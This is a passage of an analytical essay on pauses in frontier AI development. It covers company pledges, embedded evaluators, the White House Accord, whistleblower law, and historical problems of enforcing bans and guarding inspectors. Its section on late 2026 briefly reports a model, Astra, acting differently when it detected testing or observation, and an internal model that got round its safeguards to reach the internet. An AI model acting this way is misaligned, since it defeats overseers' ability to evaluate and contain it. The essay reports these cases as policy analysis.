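Musk did not strictly break the terms he had signed, because the first Grok model was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own tests. But a six-month pause would have helped a new company most, since it could have hired staff and bought chips while the leading companies paused. In July 2023 Musk said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but did not think this was realistic. He may well have meant it, but nobody could have told from his conduct whether he did.

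None of the leading developers announced a pause in response to the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have learned little from the extra time.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its removal

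In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes an early test of the policy. In February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were about to release their own models, but he told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. If they had confirmed the danger and the safeguards had not been ready, the policy would have required the company to weaken the model or postpone the release.

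A year later Anthropic dropped the pledge. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals raced ahead. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

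OpenAI already had a similar exception. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Kaplan's reasoning is sound if a pause by one company only changes which company builds the dangerous model. But Amodei himself says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company will seldom have the significant lead that the promise requires. The promise therefore lapses when competition is fiercest and companies are most likely to rush. Because both companies allow exceptions like these, one careless release by a third could lead both to lower their standards.

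### What the companies stopped in late 2026

A pause may commit a company to very little. In August OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could detect that it was being tested in around half of the safety tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

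A wider pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Business Standard reports that an internal model had got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. By 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described the pause in the past tense and said that it had come "at a real competitive cost". It did not say when the pause ended or what safeguards had justified ending it, so readers could not judge that cost.

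The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. He said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve security and alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he denied that any particular incident had prompted the delay and said the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

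According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in his notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research was continuing during the delay and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period that begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for all companies.

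| | What stops | What continues | Who ends it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | OpenAI | Little beyond its own statements |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic, which may extend it | When the next model appears, though not when training began |
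| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research with a new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety work, and research with older models | It ends by itself, but Anthropic decides which models count | Nothing, unless someone inside reports it |
| OpenAI's proposed ceiling | Nothing yet | Everything | "Society", under standards that do not yet exist | Scores that OpenAI calculates itself |

From outside, a company that delays a model out of caution looks much like one that has missed its deadline.

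METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace held for a year but all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress instead of twice as much. The actual loss is likely to be smaller because some research continues. The 14-day wait also has a modest effect, because a company that trained a new frontier model every three months would be without its newest one for about 15 per cent of the time and could use the previous one meanwhile.

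The delay is larger relative to the gap between competitors. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so Amodei can fairly call it substantial. It may set Anthropic back considerably against OpenAI and Google while hardly slowing the technology.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a further reason for going first. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because staff and customers favour the companies that adopt them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI promised within days to admit outside evaluators as Anthropic had, which is some evidence for this. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up weeks of training.

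### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

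To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The software first splits a passage into N tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model assigns the whole passage a probability P, then

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

and a lower score is better. A score of 16 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

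The score depends on how the software splits the text. Suppose another company's software divides the same passage into twice as many tokens, and its model gives the passage the same probability. The two models predict the passage equally well, but the second scores 4, the square root of the first model's 16. Researchers can correct for this by calculating the score per character, but both companies would still have to use the same text and run the test honestly.

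Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. He also admits that they don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its training. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

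Companies normally want their models to score as well as possible, but under a ceiling, a company whose model was approaching the limit would benefit from a worse score. It could lower the score by choosing a passage that is unusually difficult for its model.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and it cannot limit any company until someone supplies those details.

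### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. These are outside experts with employee-level access to a company. They can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

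Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak the architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Restricting these details could matter a great deal, since a new architecture can sharply cut the number of chips a model needs, as the transformer did.

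METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR has more freedom than SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR's terms also seem to have taken some negotiation. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access.

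Clubic reports that evaluators may not own a stake in Anthropic or depend on it for money or operations. The six also work separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. METR relies mainly on donations and has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Faculty presumably expects a fee. A paid evaluator that the company chose has to consider whether a harsh report will lose it the next contract, and even an unpaid one may fear losing its access.

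Anthropic compares its arrangement with independent researchers to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

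METR differs from bank examiners more in legal power than in staffing. The state appoints bank examiners, a bank cannot send them away, and the regulator can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can only publish what it finds. That is still an advantage, because American bank examiners generally have to keep their findings confidential.

In its first report, in November, METR used internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and it attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. No outsider could have established this from public information. But the report came out before Amodei announced the waiting period, so it could not show whether Anthropic was keeping to it.

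An article reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026) claims that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If this is accurate, readers can see METR's conclusion but little of the evidence for it, and the right to comment on redactions matters more than the absence of a veto. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not given the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

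### Auditors under the White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to make sure problems get fixed.

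In the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so it could pass with weak controls that work as planned. No government body appoints the auditors, and they don't all have to use the same method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards.

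None of the four layers requires a company to stop or slow any training. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. For now the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the audited company's board.

### Employees who report their employer

California has given some company promises legal force. Its law SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

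SB 53 may not cover every limit that a company announces. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise made elsewhere, such as the 14-day wait, may fall outside that framework. The fine is also tiny for a company that had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The share sale may be a stronger deterrent, because American securities law punishes companies that materially mislead investors, and Anthropic has told investors that it is delaying a model.

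SB 53 also protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who does not work on safety but discovers colleagues breaking the 14-day wait might not be covered. Reporting a broken promise that is neither illegal nor plainly dangerous may not be protected either.

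In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors generally, and protect reports of substantial dangers to public safety even when nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to make staff give up these rights. There is good reason for that clause, because until May 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

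Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and pending bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January. 80,000 Hours sees some signs that the new Congress may have large majorities for protecting AI whistleblowers, perhaps large enough to override a veto. Whistleblower protection would be among the easier parts of an AI law to pass, and companies that mean to keep their promises have little to fear from it.

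### The charge of self-interested regulation

Critics suspect that companies calling for limits want to restrain their competitors more than themselves. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's established firms shape its rules for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The Chinese newspaper Global Times made a similar charge. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper's description of Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

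AI companies have tried to write the rules. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that one of its leading lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. When OpenAI published a legislative framework, most commentators asked why it had written one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute instead criticized OpenAI for presenting the obligations as a simple list, when they had to come in a certain order and had prerequisites that OpenAI hadn't stated. If Congress passed the list without first putting those prerequisites in place, companies could comply on paper while nobody could check them.

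The effect on competitors depends on the rule. Audits, risk reports and resident evaluators cost a company with billions in revenue relatively little, but could be a heavy burden for a small one. A waiting period for frontier models only holds back the leaders while the rest catch up. A capability threshold could favour either group. If regulators set it just above what the leading companies already have, those companies would keep their models and everyone behind them would have to pass a test first, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off favoured countries that had already exploded a nuclear bomb.

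Some of Amodei's requests are hard to explain as regulatory capture. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company looking for cheap and predictable regulation would more likely ask for the opposite. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI is open and the public distrusts the industry. The leaked bill is some evidence against Tabarrok's argument, because people outside Congress were not supposed to see it.

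Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not expect the day's news as a whole to hurt the company, but the rise doesn't show how they judged the delay apart from Anthropic's other announcements.

### Why the companies ask for a law

Amodei shares his critics' doubts about voluntary limits. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He argues that only a law can make compliance widespread. Companies face the same assurance game as states. OpenAI wrote that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

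AI companies that agreed to postpone their next products might break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals to restrict what they produce. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei therefore wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Such an exemption would need careful limits, because companies could also use meetings about safety to discuss prices or keep out newcomers.

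According to Diario TI, the two November proposals differ mainly in who decides, with Anthropic relying on the law and OpenAI on an agreement among laboratories. But OpenAI has at other times asked for governments to take part. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).

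Anthropic has asked for stronger rules over the year. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency was no longer enough, and Amodei called for mandatory testing. By November, he wanted officials to be able to block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Such a law would not cover Chinese models. Amodei puts the American lead over them at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and he rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers this far too little time. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause American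 AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

Amodei has made one promise that does not depend on rivals or Congress. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi replies that Amodei has not explained how he would find this out, or why he would then act on it. The promise takes effect only if Amodei's belief changes, which an evaluator cannot check the way it can check whether a training run has started.

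The law Amodei proposes would move some of these decisions from companies to officials, who could lengthen the waiting period and decide which models to block. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, considers the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the people who could switch it off. All five of Amodei's principles for legislation impose duties on companies, and a government that could block every company's models might still let its own military use them.

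## Keeping the enforcer under control

A government that can block every company's AI models while its own army uses them already has some of the power that people fear in an enforcer. Enforcing a worldwide ban would take much more. An enforcer that could find and close a hidden laboratory in any country could probably also shut down a newspaper or an opposition party. But one too weak to do so may be unable to stop a great power from cheating.

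### Kurzweil's warning about totalitarian control

Ray Kurzweil told a US House committee that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, "which would require a Brave New World totalitarian scenario" (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003), a reference to Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that controls people from before birth. A ban that broad would put officials inside chip factories, hospitals and materials laboratories.

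He had also argued in his reply to Joy that a broad ban would drive research underground. In a magazine article quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he warned that moving research into "dark government programs" would likewise help dangerous uses dominate.

His predictions of total control and underground research are much easier to reconcile if the state itself does the research than if private evaders do, because a state that watched everybody would leave evaders few places to hide. A totalitarian government could suppress everyone else's research and continue its own, and nobody would be free to report it.

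### Bostrom's freedom tags

Postrel said that Joy's inspectors would have to watch every garage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what that might involve in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely if research continues and the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion, and he thinks the true proportion is plausibly higher.

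Bostrom considers giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising", since it would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which would itself be catastrophic. He does favour avoiding particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. But if someone has already invented a technology that would by default destroy civilization, he thinks only extremely effective policing could stop every attacker in time.

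He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the pictures and sound in real time and passes any suspicious feed to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI systems monitor the officials.

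Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For the 2019 population, that is almost $1.1 trillion, or about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1 per cent only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, but governments could afford the system by either measure.

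Monitoring the tags would also take few people. Suppose the software wrongly flags one person in a thousand each day, and an official takes ten minutes to dismiss each alarm. About 170,000 officials working eight-hour shifts could handle the resulting eight million alarms, or one official for every 48,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about one person for every 180. A ruler who depends on a large police force has to worry that many of its members will refuse an order, and the tags would remove much of that worry.

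Bostrom concedes most of the dangers himself. Surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that an alternative worked better.

He also considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, since a black ball might give only hours or days of warning. He admits that this would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on, but replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He does not conclude whether the benefits justify the risk overall.

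As a safeguard, he suggests a system that works only if several independent parties agree, and that shows each official only the information they need. The invented numbers below illustrate the difficulty. Five bodies each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Attempted abuses that succeed | Emergencies in which the system fails to start |
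|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.001% | 23% |
| Any four | 0.05% | 2% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring four keys looks like a good compromise, but only if the five bodies decide independently. If one government appoints all of them, it may control every key.

Even a perfect system of tags would do little to restrain governments. Bostrom says stronger control at home may have made past wars worse, because it helped states tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He therefore wants effective global governance as well, to stop states from using a dangerous technology. The global body might keep nuclear weapons in case a country defied the rules, or one dominant superpower might impose them. Everyone else would then have to trust an armed enforcer, as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan.

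### How much watching an AI ban would need

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a ban on superintelligence could be much less intrusive. They respond to the objection that a ban would be totalitarian in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so one more ban would add little to their power. Officials could monitor the large data centres that leading AI systems need and leave ordinary people alone. The treaties Yudkowsky and Soares favour would also forbid governments from building superintelligence.

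They concede that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and algorithms keep improving, but they argue that humanity does not have to allow those improvements. So the ban has to cover research as well as data centres, and research is harder to police.

The size of this problem depends on how fast algorithms would improve under a ban. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run on the scale of the largest ones in 2025 takes about 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days. If the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a single chip could do the same job in 100 days after just under eleven years of progress. If the ban slowed that fall to one-sixth a year, reaching that point would take about 65 years. At the faster rate, inspectors would eventually have to look for individual chips on people's desks, but at the slower rate they could watch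 large buildings for decades.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects something closer to the first case in the long run, and argues that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would make permanent tyranny much more likely. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes both forecasts. It predicts that algorithms would improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries.

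AI Impacts' main precedent is American nuclear power. For 35 years after 1978, nobody in the United States started building a nuclear plant that was later finished. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense, and the rest of society carried on. This took neither a nuclear war nor an Orwellian state, which someone who learned of it in 1978 might have expected. Research did not simply move abroad, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. AI Impacts also mentions geoengineering, where opposition has prevented even much of the research, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In its view, innovation depends on a few places with the right mix of people, money and institutions, and rarely moves elsewhere when regulation crushes it.

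These cases are good evidence that ordinary regulation can stop commercial research without a police state, but weaker evidence about governments. An electricity company that gives up nuclear power can burn gas instead, but a general who gives up superintelligence has no obvious substitute if a rival builds it. AI Impacts acknowledges that the Soviet biological weapons programme is a problem for its argument, and notes that AI is easier than most technologies to copy and to develop remotely.

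The two sides also disagree less about the next few decades than they seem to. AI Impacts says most of its evidence comes from pauses of about fifty years, and Barnett has argued that existing institutions might manage a pause that long. He thinks a thousand-year pause would need something more drastic. AI Impacts doubts that even a police state would last a thousand years, because each new generation of leaders would have to keep believing in it.

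### Who guards the guards

An enforcer that left ordinary people alone would still know where the world's large chip clusters were and have the power to shut them down, so somebody would have to watch it. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, in a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had said it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

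In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) pointed out that people who design rules often consider only the moves the rules allow, while real players also consider breaking them. Enforcement succeeds when legal moves are more attractive than illegal ones, to the guards as well as to everyone else.

Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could end in several places. Some punishments need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. The inference-only chips proposed in October 2026 would work in a similar way, though somebody would still have to watch the factory. The chain could also end with guards who are honest and powerful enough to discipline those below them. Hurwicz called these people "intervenors" and thought that they existed but were rare.

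Dishonest officials may also behave well out of self-interest. In one account, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials set up a sting and had the culprits arrested. They may well have done so because it advanced their careers and protected them from blame. In a democracy, voters can also act against corruption by removing officials who tolerate it.

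Hurwicz also suggested that guards could watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three people are enough for every guard to be watched.

He said the circle works if watching people makes them behave truthfully, which is a lot to assume. Suppose guard 1 steals the treasure and offers guard 2 a share. Guard 2 ought to be afraid of guard 3, but guard 1, the thief, is responsible for keeping guard 3 honest. The circle then needs at least one guard nobody can bribe. If guard 3 is honest and can punish guard 2, guard 2 has a good reason to report the theft.

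If each of three guards independently has a 30 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 2.7 per cent. But if one ministry recruits all three from the same unit, that chance could be much closer to 30 per cent. The guards also have to be able to punish each other, which is difficult when they are countries and one is far stronger than the rest.

Voters can also fail as a check, because they cannot punish a programme they don't know about and may approve of one that promises their country a decisive advantage. Hurwicz accepted that some rules cannot work in some societies, and suggested Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, as an example. Many of the citizens who were supposed to hold the police to account were buying alcohol themselves.

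### When people can act together against a ruler

A ruler who commands the police may still obey limits if enough people would resist him for breaking them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models this as a coordination problem between two groups of citizens. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. Each group loses something by resisting him, and resistance succeeds only if both take part.

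Suppose, for illustration, that each victim of a violation loses 3 and each group that resists loses 1. If the ruler harms both groups, each should resist when it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will. If he harms only one group, the other loses 1 by helping and gains nothing immediately. It may still help if it expects to be the next victim, but the ruler can discourage this by sharing some of what he took. Weingast argues that citizens will find it hard to overcome such differences without some central direction.

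A constitution can provide that direction by defining in advance which acts count as violations. Everyone then knows when to resist, and knows that others know this too. Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. James II had relied on the Tories against their rivals, the Whigs, but then attacked the Tories' interests too. In 1688 leaders of both parties joined forces against him, and in 1689 the Declaration of Rights set out what later monarchs could not do.

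An AI treaty could use the same method. If every cluster of more than 16 chips had to be on a register, other countries could clearly tell when someone broke the rule, whereas they could argue over what counts as "defensive purposes". An enforcer might even want to be bound in this way, because other states have little reason to open their laboratories to a government that can later ignore its promises.

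But a cheating enforcer can still divide its opponents. If the United States secretly built a forbidden system, it could use the system to offer its allies medicines or military protection, leaving only its rivals with a reason to object. In Weingast's model, the two groups can always bring the ruler down together, but a hundred governments might be unable to bring down an enforcer once it had a decisive weapon, so they would have to act on early evidence, while the violation still looked small. Universal surveillance would make resistance harder still, since a ruler with access to everyone's freedom tag could hear opponents planning it.

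### How American intelligence used the UN inspectors

The UN inspectors who uncovered Iraq's germ weapons worked for the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for three years to spy on the Iraqi army. Gellman (1999) based the report on classified documents and accounts from American officials, many of whom spoke anonymously.

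UNSCOM had cameras and other monitoring equipment at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them that could pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Most of the messages were routine military ones, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in when an army corps rotated its troops.

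The commission's leaders already knew about another eavesdropping operation, which listened for Iraqi attempts to hide weapons from the inspectors. The Americans wanted their own source so they would not depend on an international body that might stop operating. Gellman's sources said the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the antennas but did not tell Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran the commission, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler.

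American officials had considered the danger of discrediting arms control, but went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high (a large G in the earlier model) and they thought discovery unlikely (a small p). Part of the loss from discovery would fall on the UN.

Some details remain doubtful. Ekeus told Gellman he did not believe the story, because Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything strange. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether the commission had known. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that in January officials described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspections. By March, spokesmen for four parts of the government would no longer repeat the earlier denial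 that they had placed agents on the teams.

The Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility, and that information from the commission's other eavesdropping had reportedly helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Iraq had been obstructing inspections for months, and the inspectors had left just before the bombing, weeks before the main reports appeared, so Vest and Madsen (1999) oversimplify when they say that the revelations killed UNSCOM. But Iraq had long claimed that the inspectors were spies, and the reports made its refusal to readmit them much easier to defend. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002, so for almost four years nobody on the ground could check the claims about Iraqi weapons that helped to start a war in March 2003.

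Several people noticed the spying while it was going on, but none of them made the Americans stop. They were watching each other, like the guards in Hurwicz's circle. UNSCOM technicians detected bursts of radio signals when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but could not identify their source. An Iranian agent noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be running a listening post from the UN's headquarters in Baghdad. The British intercepted his message and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation, but did not get one. Britain was a close ally and did not make the matter public, and Iran had little to gain by revealing what its agent in Baghdad could see.

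### Separating the inspectors from the police

If rivals inspect each other on equal terms, each has a reason not to misuse its access. American and Russian inspectors at each other's missile factories could expect the other side to answer any trick with one of its own. Inspections in Iraq went only one way, so Iraq could not retaliate by planting antennas at an American base. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China could deter each other from misusing inspections, but a smaller country could not deter either of them.

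Adding inspectors from more countries does not necessarily solve this. Vest and Madsen say that other governments, notably those of France and Russia, also used UNSCOM inspectors as spies. If so, each had a reason to keep quiet about the others.

Separating inspection from punishment should also make an inspectorate less dangerous. Inspectors who cannot bomb or fine anyone are less useful to an ambitious ruler, and whoever punishes violations has to persuade independent inspectors first. Iraq formally had this arrangement, because UNSCOM looked for weapons and the Security Council decided what to do about them. But the United States lent staff and equipment to the inspectors and then bombed Iraq without a new decision by the Council. A real separation would also have to forbid inspectors from giving a government information it could use to choose targets.

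According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. It also said monitoring should serve only to carry out Security Council resolutions. Using UN employees would have helped, since the technicians who built the relay stations were on loan. But a UN employee can also secretly work for his own government. When inspectors went back to Iraq in 2002, their head, Hans Blix, said he could not rule out spies on his team, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. He promised to order any he found off the team.

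An inspectorate also needs enough money to buy and maintain its own equipment. UNSCOM depended on contributing governments for its technology, and the United States was best placed to supply it. Evaluators who work inside an AI company on computers it provides are similarly dependent on the company.

### Published findings and expiry dates

Publishing what inspectors find, including what they learn about each other, makes it harder for a few governments to agree to stay silent. It also helps other countries act together in the way Weingast describes, because each knows that the rest have seen the same evidence. Iran, Britain and UNSCOM's technicians each knew part of the story by 1997, but the public did not learn it until newspapers pieced it together two years later. Vest and Madsen note that even then, the first accounts disagreed about which agencies and methods were involved. A formal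 duty to report suspected misuse might have produced a clearer account sooner, if reports did not have to go through the American deputy chairman.

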